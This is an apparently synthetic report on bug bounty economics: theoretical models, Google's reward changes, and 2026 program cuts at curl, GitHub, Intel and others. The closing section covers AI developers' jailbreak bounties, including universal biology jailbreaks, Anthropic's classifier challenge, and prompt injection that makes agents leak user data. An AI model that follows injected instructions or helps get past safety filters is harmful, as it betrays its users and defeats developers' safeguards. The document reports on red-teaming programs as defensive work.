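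A maker's in-house search also lowers the expected reward for outside hunters, because a hunter who reports a flaw the maker has found but not fixed usually gets nothing. If the maker already knows about half the flaws that hunters find, the hunters' expected reward halves, and so does the number of hunters competing. That reduction helps with easy flaws, but the lower reward may also discourage work on hard ones, because hunters can't see which flaws the maker knows about. The maker can reduce this problem by fixing its own findings quickly.

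*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) calls it a major open question whether the valuable flaws that outsiders report differ from those a company would find itself. The company should run a cheap scan if it would catch the flaws that outsiders keep reporting, but the bounty is probably worth keeping if outsiders report flaws that repeated scans miss.

### Adding attackers to the race

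Attackers may be looking for the same flaw as the hunters. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models this as a game between a maker, expert hunters, non-expert hunters and attackers. Experts can find severe flaws, non-experts can find only minor ones, and attackers want only severe ones.

The maker moves first, choosing when to release its product and how much to pay for severe and minor flaws. Waiting longer leaves fewer flaws in the product but reduces sales. Hunters and attackers see these choices, then decide simultaneously how hard to search. Only the first to find a severe flaw gains anything. A hunter who finds it first receives the bounty and some reputation. If an attacker finds it first, the attacker profits from the flaw and the maker pays for the breach.

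The maker's best bounty for a severe flaw is:

p = ½ × (T + W × c_w ÷ c_b − R) − ½ × c_w × s × (s − 1) ÷ (m × K)

Here, T is what a breach costs the maker, W is what an attacker expects to gain, and R is the value of the hunter's reputation. Searching costs hunters c_w and attackers c_b. The number of attackers is m, and the total number of attackers and experts is s. K is the chance that a severe flaw remains at release.

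If both sides have the same search costs, the best bounty rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar that a breach would cost the maker or earn the attacker. It falls by 50 cents for each dollar's worth of reputation the bounty hunter gains, so public credit can partly replace cash. For a minor flaw, the best bounty is half the expected cost of leaving it for a user to discover.

Gal-Or and colleagues point out that the maker must offer more if AI reduces attackers' costs by more than hunters'. The formula also gives a higher bounty when both costs fall equally. For example, with two experts, two attackers, T at 20, W at 10, R at 2 and K at 0.5, the best bounty rises from 2 to 5 if both sides' search costs fall from 2 to 1.5.

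*Crowdsearch* gives the opposite advice because it assumes that more people can join when the reward rises. The model with attackers has a fixed number of hunters, so a larger reward makes each of them search harder, and each extra dollar buys more effort when searching is cheaper. *Crowdsearch* is closer to the case of an easy flaw that anyone with a public AI model could find, while the model with attackers is a better fit for a severe flaw that only a few people on each side can find. Together, they are a good argument for paying less for easy flaws and more for severe ones that are hard to find.

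A maker that runs a private program can also choose how many experts to invite. According to the model, it should invite about half as many experts as there are attackers, or about five if there are ten attackers. With more rivals, each expert has a smaller chance of winning and puts in less effort. In one of the *Crowdsearch* examples, inviting four experts instead of two lowers the chance of finding the flaw from 31% to 29%, although the chance rises again with larger groups.

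In the model, a bounty program always increases the maker's profit unless attackers gain so much, relative to their costs, that competing with them is too expensive. With a program, the maker also releases its product earlier, although Gal-Or and colleagues caution that this depends on handling reports and fixing flaws quickly. Both results assume that the maker pays nothing to read reports. The researchers acknowledge that some makers may do better without a program once its fixed costs are included.

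### When anti-spam rules hurt the maker

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) adds the cost of triage and friction to this model. Friction is anything that makes it harder for hunters to take part, such as a deposit, a limit on reports or a demand for a working exploit. Experts join only if their expected gain makes up for the friction. Attackers don't use the bounty platform, so they don't face this friction.

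More friction therefore has two effects on the maker. Fewer experts take part, so attackers win more of the races and breaches cost more. The maker also receives fewer reports, so it spends less on triage. In the main example, there are ten attackers and the bounty stays the same while friction rises, which reduces the number of experts from about 26 to nine. The table shows the maker's total cost for breaches, severe-flaw bounties and triage, in the model's own units:

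| Triage burden | Cost with low friction | Cost with high friction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

Friction hurts the maker when the triage burden is below about 0.211 and helps when it is above that. The triage burden combines the cost of handling a report with the number of reports that a given amount of searching produces, and a maker can't measure it directly. At the threshold, triage accounts for about 13% of the maker's total cost before friction rises. In this example, a maker that spends a larger share than that on triage gains from the stricter rules.

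The threshold is higher for makers with more to lose. It falls to 0.118 if a breach costs 10 instead of 30, and rises to 0.849 if a breach costs 100. A bank should therefore be more cautious than the maker of a simple game about discouraging hunters. When a breach costs 100, though, the added friction drives away every expert, so the comparison is in effect between having a program and having none.

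These numbers are illustrative, and the main example probably overstates the harm from friction because attackers win most of its races. When Oyama and colleagues changed the attackers' gains so that attackers won between 5% and 50% of races, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. The model also assumes that hunters and attackers look for the same flaws. If they mostly look for different ones, losing hunters does less harm. These rules exist to stop junk reports, but the model has no junk reports and so leaves out this benefit.

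In the main example, a maker that adjusts its bounty never gains from friction, because it can reduce the number of hunters more cheaply by paying less. But paying less works only if the number of reports depends on the bounty, and the recent surge in reports followed the arrival of AI tools, not a rise in rewards.

A filter that rejected only junk would be better than friction because it would reduce triage work without losing good hunters, but such a filter is hard to build. The security company GitGuardian found that triagers had dismissed reports of leaked private keys because the reporters hadn't proved that the keys could be exploited, which they could have done only by carrying out an attack.

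Oyama and colleagues suggest a test that a maker can apply to its own records. A new rule has certainly helped if the savings on triage and bounties exceed the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Suppose a rule saves $200,000 and the maker receives four fewer such reports. The maker can be sure the rule helped only if a breach would cost less than $50,000. The test is strict because it assumes attackers find every flaw the hunters no longer report, so a rule can fail it and still be worthwhile.

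A bounty platform could easily miss the harm. With fewer rivals, each remaining expert has a better chance of being first, so average earnings and success rates can improve even as the group finds fewer flaws.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

The best field evidence predates the AI surge. In July 2024, Google raised rewards in its main bounty program for the first time in about a decade. The maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive services (Tier 0) rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the lowest tier did not change.

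Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the flaws reported before and after the increase. Their data covered January 2023 to December 2024 and included 957 flaws from 487 hunters. For comparison, they used two other Google programs that had not changed their published rewards. For each type of flaw, they calculated the elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the payment doubles the number of flaws.

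| Type of flaw | Flaws per month | Average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 to 48.3 | $1,507 to $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 to 15.3 | $2,292 to $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08–0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 to 4.7 | $5,064 to $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36–5.39) |

"High merit" means Google's reviewers judged the report exceptionally good. The response was greatest for Tier 0, where the number of flaws rose from well under one a month to more than three. The elasticity was 7.24, but with so few flaws the true figure could be anywhere from 2.2 to 32.

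A flaw's tier depends on which service it affects, while its severity depends on what an attacker could do with it. The increase therefore seems to have been effective at directing hunters toward the services Google cared about most, but the response for severe flaws in general was weak. Part of the gain came from Tier 2, whose share of all flaws fell by about half.

Established hunters drove much of the increase in Tier 0 and high-merit flaws. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a few of those who joined after the increase were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that professional hunters go where the pay is best, while people who come across flaws during ordinary use will report them for any reasonable reward.

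The evidence that higher rewards caused the increase is strongest for Tier 0. For all flaws together, a test for a sudden jump in July 2024 was inconclusive. That October, Google launched a separate program with similar rewards for its Cloud products, and the publicity may have attracted hunters. When the researchers left out Cloud flaws, the overall increase disappeared, but Tier 0 and high-merit flaws still became more common.

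The elasticities also depend on average payments, which change with the mix of flaws as well as with the published rewards. In the comparison programs, the average payment rose by 76% even though the published rewards stayed much the same. In the main program, the shift toward Tier 0 flaws would have raised the average payment even if the rewards had not changed, so the overall elasticity of 0.21 may understate how strongly hunters responded to the new rewards. A low figure is still plausible, because an earlier study of HackerOne programs by Sridhar and Ng also found that hunters responded only weakly to pay.

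### Whether hunters still respond the same way

Curl's experience suggests that the number of reports no longer depends much on rewards. The project ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-written reports. On April 11, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, mostly with help from AI, and that their quality remained high. Willison (2026), in *26th May 2026*, quotes him as writing that the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Many of these reports were useful, and in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg announced that the October release would fix 22 flaws.

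In the simple race, nobody would search if the reward were zero, so these hunters must have wanted something else, such as public credit, practice or publicity for an AI product. Money may still have mattered at curl, though. The tools improved just as the reward disappeared, so reports might have risen even faster with a bounty. Ending the bounty may also have driven away people who were sending junk for money, which would help explain why the reports got better. Before it ended, Stenberg acknowledged that even a lower reward would put off some highly skilled hunters.

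Wang and colleagues counted only distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities, so Google's 2024 results can't show how the total number of reports would change. A larger reward might have brought in many more duplicates and false reports without affecting their figures. They also measured the response to an increase, and hunters may respond differently to a cut. If the overall elasticity of 0.21 also applied to cuts, halving the average payment would reduce the number of distinct flaws reported by only about 10%.

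The effect of a higher reward is hardest to predict for the most valuable flaws. AI lets professionals do more in a week, so a higher reward could now bring in more reports of Tier 0 flaws than it did in 2024, or fewer if the flaws they can find are running out. Reports of Tier 0 and high-merit flaws seemed to taper off in late 2025, which Wang and colleagues suggest could mean that these flaws had become harder to find.

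Repeating the study with Google's 2026 changes would help, since the company cut some rewards while raising others. A comparison with 2025 would mix the effect of the new rewards with that of better AI tools. Comparing flaws whose rewards rose with flaws whose rewards fell would be more informative, but only if AI had made both easier to find by about the same amount. Google's program now targets flaws that automated tools struggle to detect, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*, so AI probably hasn't helped equally with both.

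## How bounty programs changed their rewards in 2026

In 2026, bounty programs changed their rewards because hunters with AI tools were sending them far more reports. Many programs cut their rewards for ordinary flaws or stopped paying altogether. Only a few raised rewards, and the increases weren't always for the flaws that are hardest to find.

### False reports, then valid ones

AI caused two problems for bounty programs. At first, people submitted large numbers of reports about flaws that did not exist. Then, from about March 2026, many more of the reports were correct.

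Curl, the file-transfer tool, had both problems in turn. The project began paying rewards in April 2019 and confirmed 87 vulnerabilities, for which it paid finders over $100,000 (Stenberg 2026, *The pressure*, and earlier posts on his blog). In most of those years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the number of reports the team had to read to find one vulnerability rose from six or seven to over 20. Assuming each report takes $100 worth of work, the cost of reading rose from under $700 per vulnerability to over $2,000, while the average reward was about $1,150.

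For years, the money for curl's rewards had come from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that pools donations to reward people who find flaws in open-source software. Ending the rewards on January 31, 2026 therefore saved the curl team time rather than money. Some people had suggested keeping the rewards and charging a small fee for each report. Stenberg rejected that because handling refunds and international payments would create more work, and because a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws.

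The number of reports fell substantially in February, then rose to record levels in the spring. The new reports were long, detailed and much more accurate. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities, more than ever before. Many programs on HackerOne also received more valid reports.

A program can discourage false reports by ending payments or demanding proof, but valid reports create work whether or not the program pays for them. For each one, Stenberg has to confirm the flaw, write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code and write an advisory for users.

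Other programs did not follow the same sequence. HackerOne told the curl team that Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects that paid bounties, had seen no meaningful increase in reports over the year before curl stopped paying. Apple was still complaining about false reports in August 2026, and Google was in October.

### Cuts and closures

The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new reports in the spring. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* attributes the pause to an influx of AI-assisted research. *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the fund then cut its payments. The payment for a critical flaw fell 76%, from $9,250 to $2,257, and the payment for a medium-severity flaw fell 84%, from $1,843 to $297.

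The pause also stopped rewards at Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser and had belonged to the scheme since 2016. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project did not make this decision. Volunteers run the project and have no budget of their own for bounties.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, split its program in two. Its public rewards fell by about half on July 27, to judge by the headline of Antipov (2026), in *Найдёте уязвимость — получите вдвое меньше. GitHub меняет правила игры с 27 июля*. Researchers whom GitHub invites to a new permanent program receive three to four times as much:

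| Severity | Public reward | Reward for invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

To qualify, a researcher needs one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. GitHub wants to reward quality over quantity, but the last route rewards quantity. Someone who uses AI to find seven low-severity flaws earns $1,750 at the public rates and can then earn $1,000 for each additional one, without finding anything difficult.

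Intel replaced its bounty program with an unpaid reporting channel in mid-September. Antipov reports that the old program paid up to $100,000 for hardware flaws, $30,000 for firmware, $10,000 for software and $5,000 for cloud services, which may be why published accounts differ on the maximum reward. Intel gave no reason for the change, and Antipov warns against attributing it directly to AI.

Google tried stricter rules before it suspended its open-source program. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported in March that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions. The announcement it quotes is milder. In it, Google asks for better proof, such as a reproduction of the bug in its automated testing system. Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026) traces the change to complaints about invented bugs and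 real ones that hardly mattered.

The stricter rules evidently weren't enough, because on October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. It said that the "vast majority" of the automated submissions it was receiving were invalid. Poireault (2026) notes in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that the program is one of Google's narrower ones, with rewards from $100 to $31,337. Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain (the systems that build and deliver the code) and plans to give an update in early 2027.

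Requiring proof works only if people without it don't send reports. When a model can write a report in minutes, they lose almost nothing by sending one anyway, and Google still has to read it. A deposit or a limit on the number of reports would be harder to ignore than a proof requirement.

### Apple's limit on open reports

Apple kept its program open but limited how many unresolved reports each researcher can have. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* summarizes a Financial Times article about the startup Bynario, which used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks. Bynario reached the limit after sending Apple five reports in 2026, so it could not report a bug that could give an attacker full control of a Mac.

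Researchers can ask Apple for a higher limit, and Apple has since contacted Bynario and begun reviewing its findings. Still, a rule meant to stop junk reports delayed one that may have been serious, which is a real example of the harm that friction can cause in the economic models. GitHub's new limit could have the same effect, because it allows people without a good enough record only four reports at first.

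Under its current guidelines, Apple may also stop processing a person's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly submit invalid ones, including unchecked AI findings. It makes an exception for a report that shows the hunter captured a "target flag", a marker hidden in Apple's operating systems that can be reached only by getting past a particular defense. Apple can check the capture with a program. Judging by the models, this is close to the best filter because it rejects false reports with little burden on good hunters, although it doesn't cover every kind of flaw.

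The guidelines also change how hunters compete. Apple pays for the first complete report, even if someone else sent an incomplete one earlier, so hunters gain less by rushing in a vague claim. Someone building an exploit chain can submit part of it right away for a reward and add the rest later, as long as Apple has not yet released the fix. This reduces the risk of losing the whole reward because someone else finds the same flaws while the hunter is working on the remaining parts.

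### Programs that paid more

The largest increase came before the 2026 surge. In November 2025, Apple doubled its top award to $2 million, for an exploit chain that takes over a device without any action by the victim. Bonuses can bring the total above $5 million. The maximum for a one-click chain rose from $250,000 to $1 million, while awards fell for attacks that Apple rarely sees. Apple said that it wanted research into the methods of commercial spyware and that its new defenses had made this research harder, but it did not cite cheap AI searches as a reason.

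Google changed its Android and Chrome rewards in the spring of 2026 and cited AI as one reason. The top Android award rose from $1 million to $1.5 million. To earn it, a zero-click exploit must compromise the security chip in Pixel phones and keep working after a restart. The award for an exploit that doesn't survive a restart rose from $500,000 to $750,000. SecurityWeek reports that Google was prioritizing types of flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding.

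Chrome's bounty program cut its base reward for a memory-safety flaw, a mistake in how the browser handles memory, to $500, but paid more for flaws that were easier to reach or exploit. Researchers complained that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their former size. A complete exploit chain could still earn up to $250,000.

Google reversed part of the cut on October 13. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company quadrupled the base rates for memory-safety flaws, with a focus on complex ones. If the base was still $500, it is now $2,000. A reward cut to a tenth and then quadrupled would still be 60% lower than before. The quick reversal suggests that the first cut went too far for flaws Google still wanted to hear about.

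OpenAI raised its rewards in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the company's reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The highest base reward stayed at $100,000, but bonuses for good reports and regular contributors can now bring the total to $172,000. The rewards are for conventional security flaws in OpenAI's software.

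Microsoft and Google have also announced record total payouts, which don't necessarily mean higher rewards. Microsoft paid $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest program year (Abdullahi, 2026), compared with $17 million to 344 the year before (Microsoft, 2025). The average researcher's earnings therefore fell 28%, from about $49,400 to $35,600.

Microsoft was also paying for more kinds of flaw. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* attributes part of the increase in payouts to a new policy that made far more products eligible. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* mentions open-source software and third-party components among the additions. The higher total could be due to this policy, the use of AI, or both.

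Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 in 2024, according to heise online's *Google*. The average per researcher rose from about $17,900 to $22,900. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* shows that roughly $2.9 million of the 2025 total was awarded at four events for invited researchers. At one of these, on cloud products, Google paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or over $12,000 per report. Google was thus already paying large sums to selected researchers before GitHub set up its invited program.

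In 2026, Google cut its rewards for many individual reports but still expected its total payments to rise that year (Paganini, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*).

### Easy flaws and hard flaws

If AI has made easy flaws cheap to find and left hard ones scarce, rewards should fall for easy flaws and rise for hard ones. The table shows how closely the changes fit this prediction. All dates are in 2026 except Apple's.

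| Program | Date | Ordinary flaws | Most valuable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | November 2025 | Some up, some down | Up from $1 million to $2 million |
| curl | January | Ended | Ended |
| Internet Bug Bounty | Spring | Medium down 84% | Critical down 76% |
| Node.js | Spring | Ended | Ended |
| Google Chrome | Spring | Down, then partly restored in October | Unchanged at $250,000 |
| Google Android | Spring | Some down | Up from $1 million to $1.5 million |
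| GitHub | July | Down by about half for the public | $10,000 for the public, $30,000 or more if invited |
| Intel | September | Ended | Ended |
| Google open source | October | Paused | Paused |
| OpenAI | November | Up | Base unchanged at $100,000, more with bonuses |

The first half of the prediction fits the evidence fairly well. Nine of the ten programs cut, paused or ended at least some rewards for ordinary flaws, although Node.js and the Internet Bug Bounty should count as one case because they depended on the same fund.

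The second half has much less support. Android is the only program that clearly raised its top base reward in 2026. Apple did so earlier and for other reasons, and OpenAI raised its top reward only through bonuses. Four programs stopped paying for difficult flaws as well as easy ones. Intel's decision fits especially badly, since hardware flaws are probably among the hardest to find with a language model and had earned the highest rewards.

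The table also sorts flaws mainly by potential harm, because most programs set their rewards that way, but a critical flaw can be easy to find. Google is the only company here that said it was basing rewards on how difficult flaws are for AI to find, and it then had to raise some of the rewards it had just cut.

But a reward can become more profitable for researchers even if the amount stays the same. Google paid XBOW the full $250,000 for its Chrome chain. Based on XBOW's estimate of the time involved, the labor would once have cost more than twice that. AI reduced the cost enough to make the research profitable without a larger reward.

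The same reasoning makes the cuts look less severe. If AI makes a simple browser flaw ten times cheaper to find, a hunter who receives a tenth of the old reward keeps the same percentage profit. The cut hurts people who search by hand much more than those who use AI. In the simple race for one reward, it would also return the number of competing reports to its pre-AI level.

### Other explanations

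Lack of money explains some of the cuts at least as well as how hard the flaws are to find. The Internet Bug Bounty can pay out only what donors give. If its funds stayed the same while the number of valid critical flaws roughly quadrupled, it would have to cut each payment by about three quarters, which is close to what it did. Amounts such as $2,257 and $297 also look more like shares of a limited fund than chosen prices. If so, AI still caused the cut by producing more valid reports, but the new amounts don't reflect a judgment about what each flaw was worth.

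The work of reading reports best explains the changes at curl, Apple and Google's open-source program, because all three complained about false reports. GitHub similarly said that its queue was growing and that it wanted to reduce "noise". A program in this position has to discourage reports, but it can do so without lowering rewards. Apple, for example, kept its rewards high and limited the number of reports.

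Companies may also pay less because they can find the flaws themselves. Google provides some evidence of this. It told researchers that its own tools now explain bugs and suggest fixes, so it wants a short report that shows how to trigger the bug, not a long analysis. Apple's iOS 26.6 update fixed nearly 90 vulnerabilities, and MacRumors reports that Apple credited some of them to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

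OpenAI, by contrast, raised its rewards even though its engineers use the company's models to find flaws, reproduce them and test fixes, in a project called Defense Factory. A company that can confirm and fix flaws cheaply may get more value from each outside report. OpenAI may also want outsiders to look where its own models don't, although it raised rewards for medium-severity flaws as well as critical ones.

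The highest rewards may also be rising because the products are getting harder to attack. Both Apple and Google mention stronger defenses. Apple would have had a reason to pay more for a complete exploit chain in 2025 even if nobody had been using AI to search for flaws.

Whether these changes last may depend on their cause. A donor could restore the Internet Bug Bounty's old rates at any time, and better filters could let Google reopen its open-source program. But if companies are cutting rewards because their own searches find the same flaws, the cuts will probably last.

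### Whether people report flaws without pay

While curl offered bounties, it confirmed an average of about 13 rewarded vulnerabilities a year. In 2026, without rewards, Stenberg expected to publish 30 in the first half of the year and at least 60 by the end. At that rate, unpaid finders would be reporting more than four times as many real flaws as paid ones did, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of flaws.

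Better AI tools probably explain much of that rise, but curl also changed its reporting channel twice. It moved from HackerOne to GitHub when the bounty ended, then returned to HackerOne on March 1. Stenberg thought the first move might have caused part of the drop in reports, and the return to HackerOne could have contributed to the later rise. A change of website is a much less plausible explanation for the reports becoming more accurate.

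Curl's experience is also weak evidence about serious flaws. The project last published a high-severity vulnerability in October 2023, and every one found since has been of low or medium severity. Unpaid finders may be running cheap searches and reporting whatever turns up, and they might not spend three months on a difficult flaw without pay. Or curl may have few serious flaws left after nearly 30 years of careful work.

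People did not stop reporting to Intel as soon as it stopped paying. Its new channel had received 25 reports by September 29, about two weeks later, including some in the previous three days. But the count includes invalid reports, and there is no figure for a typical two weeks under the old program to compare it with. Antipov reports that the average time to resolution was under two days. Intel could hardly have designed and tested a hardware fix that quickly, so many of the resolved reports were probably mistakes, duplicates or minor problems.

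Work in progress could also have affected the early numbers. Someone who had spent months on a processor flaw in the hope of $100,000 might still report it after the reward disappeared, because the work was already done. The program would lose that person's reports later, when they chose a different product to study, so two weeks of reports can't measure the loss.

Node.js still accepts reports through HackerOne and has promised to handle them as quickly as before. It asked researchers to keep reporting without payment, but it has not published a count that would show whether they did. Node.js would be a better test of this than curl, because it did not choose to end its rewards and it kept the same reporting channel.

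People clearly report ordinary flaws without pay, at least to a famous project, but nobody has yet shown that they will also work unpaid to find difficult ones.

### Brokers and public release

There is no public evidence that the 2026 bounty cuts led finders to sell to brokers instead. Some may have done so unnoticed, because brokers and their suppliers rarely reveal a sale. The details of Peter Williams's first sale, in 2022, came out only when prosecutors charged him three years later.

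Most of the flaws that lost their rewards would be hard to sell to a broker. Brokers mostly want working exploits, and a single memory mistake in Chrome usually needs much more work to become one. A hunter who now gets $500 for such a mistake instead of several thousand is more likely to switch to another bounty program or stop searching than to find a government customer. Criminal forums are a more realistic outlet for simple flaws, especially in website software, but the listings BI.ZONE studied don't show whether the sellers used to be bounty hunters.

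The risk that sellers will move to brokers is greater for complete exploits, because Crowdfense's 2024 offers for iPhone and Chrome exploits were already several times the bounties. Apple's increase narrowed the gap for iPhones, but Google left its reward for a Chrome chain unchanged. If sellers do move, they are likely to start with attacks on Intel hardware, because someone with a working attack can no longer earn up to $100,000 from Intel and may have few other legal ways to be paid.

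There is also no evidence that finders are publishing flaws out of frustration. Bynario came closest when its complaint about Apple's limit reached the Financial Times, but its findings then went to Apple for review. More AI-found Linux bugs are becoming public before they are fixed, but that is because the kernel's maintainers now ask for it. Anyone attributing a future rise in early publication to lower bounties would first have to account for the effect of that rule.

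## What AI developers pay for jailbreaks and safety flaws

AI developers run separate bounty programs for flaws in how their models behave. The highest rewards are for universal jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons, and only approved researchers can compete for them. Programs open to the public generally exclude jailbreaks and cover other flaws, such as attacks on AI agents. The rewards are modest compared with those for software security flaws. OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, but Pogorelec reports that a conventional security flaw in its software can earn up to $172,000 with bonuses.

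Few developers pay for jailbreaks at all. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven of them in mid-2025, only Anthropic offered a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Google and Meta paid for some other flaws in AI systems, OpenAI had given safety researchers early access to models without announcing any payment, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had nothing. OpenAI started paying soon afterwards, with OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). The table shows how the top reward for one universal jailbreak has changed:

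| Date | Developer | What researchers attacked | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Safeguards not yet in public use | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | New filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | $25,000 |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic | Filters against biological misuse | $35,000 |
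| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until July 27 | $50,000 |

### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first researcher to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one prompt that got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology safety questions. The prompt had to work in a new chat without setting off OpenAI's moderation system. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success.

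A year earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required answers to ten questions, rather than five, for the same $25,000. It also promised $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten with several different prompts. The 2026 terms have no fixed prize for that. The number of questions is a poor measure of how hard the prize was to win, because the model's defenses had changed too.

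In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this series of short contests into a permanent private program and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a nondisclosure agreement if accepted. OpenAI did not repeat the condition that only the first finder gets paid, so a second researcher with a different universal jailbreak might also earn the full amount, but OpenAI does not promise this in the announcement.

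OpenAI also didn't say whether anyone had won the earlier prize. A developer might double a reward because nobody has claimed it, because the work has become harder, or because a successful jailbreak would now do more damage. Without published results, outsiders can't tell which of these reasons applied.

OpenAI focuses on universal jailbreaks because of how it thinks an attack would unfold. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on its newest major model, explains that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated help with problems specific to their own work. A method that keeps working is therefore more worrying than one bad answer that gets past one layer of defense. This is a sensible reason to pay most for universal jailbreaks, but a weaker reason to pay nothing for narrower ones, since an attacker could collect several.

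### Anthropic's rewards and its one published result

Anthropic began with a smaller, more exclusive program. In August 2024, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers needed an invitation, for which they could apply, and those invited could test safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. As at OpenAI, a jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Because jailbreaks had to be new, the second person to find one would presumably have earned nothing.

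The reward rose to $25,000 in May 2025, when Anthropic invited researchers in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check conversations against a written list of what the model may and may not help with. The later figure of $35,000 comes only from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the post, Anthropic still required relevant experience and a nondisclosure agreement.

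The best public evidence of what such a bounty buys is a challenge that Anthropic ran on HackerOne's platform. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a single jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system. Four teams won money. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, and two passed all the levels with several jailbreaks.

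Anthropic paid these teams $55,000, although the two advertised prizes total only $30,000. At least $25,000 went to people who were not first or did not fully meet the conditions. The payments averaged about $160 per participant, and there was one winning team for every 75,000 interactions. Many participants were probably just curious, so a skilled attacker would need far fewer attempts. Still, the filters stopped nearly all participants, but not all, and Anthropic would have had trouble learning both facts from its own staff alone.

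In the summer of 2026 Anthropic added a program for a different kind of jailbreak, one that gets its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks its filters should block. It invited security researchers to report these jailbreaks through HackerOne. The announcement gives no reward amounts. Jailbreaks that only reveal the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives from Anthropic, don't count, because Anthropic publishes those instructions.

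Anthropic disputed a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek reports that, according to Anthropic, the model had not produced some of the outputs, and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. So for Anthropic to count a jailbreak, a forbidden-looking answer must also give an attacker something they could not easily get elsewhere, and Anthropic decides whether it does.

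### What the public programs cover

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public on March 25, 2026, for flaws that could cause harm without being conventional security vulnerabilities. The first of its three categories is risks from agents (OpenAI, 2026). The main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that someone else's agent will read, such as a web page. The agent follows them and leaks its user's private information or does something harmful. The program also covers large-scale forbidden actions by agents on OpenAI's website, leaks of confidential information about how the models reason, and ways around OpenAI's bans and its controls on automated accounts.

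OpenAI's public bounty program excludes jailbreaks, such as one that makes a model use rude language or repeat information that a search engine would find easily. For jailbreaks that produce more serious content, OpenAI points researchers to its private programs. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and the company could take a specific step to fix them. That condition rules out many jailbreaks, which rarely have one specific fix.

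Google's AI bounty program sets similar limits. According to the forum post's summary of the rules, it pays most for attacks that make Google's AI take harmful actions or leak a user's sensitive data. It also pays for attacks that steal a model's parameters, or that plant something in another person's account, such as a calendar invitation, that later misleads their AI. It does not pay for getting a model to produce content that breaks Google's policies, or for false statements the model makes up.

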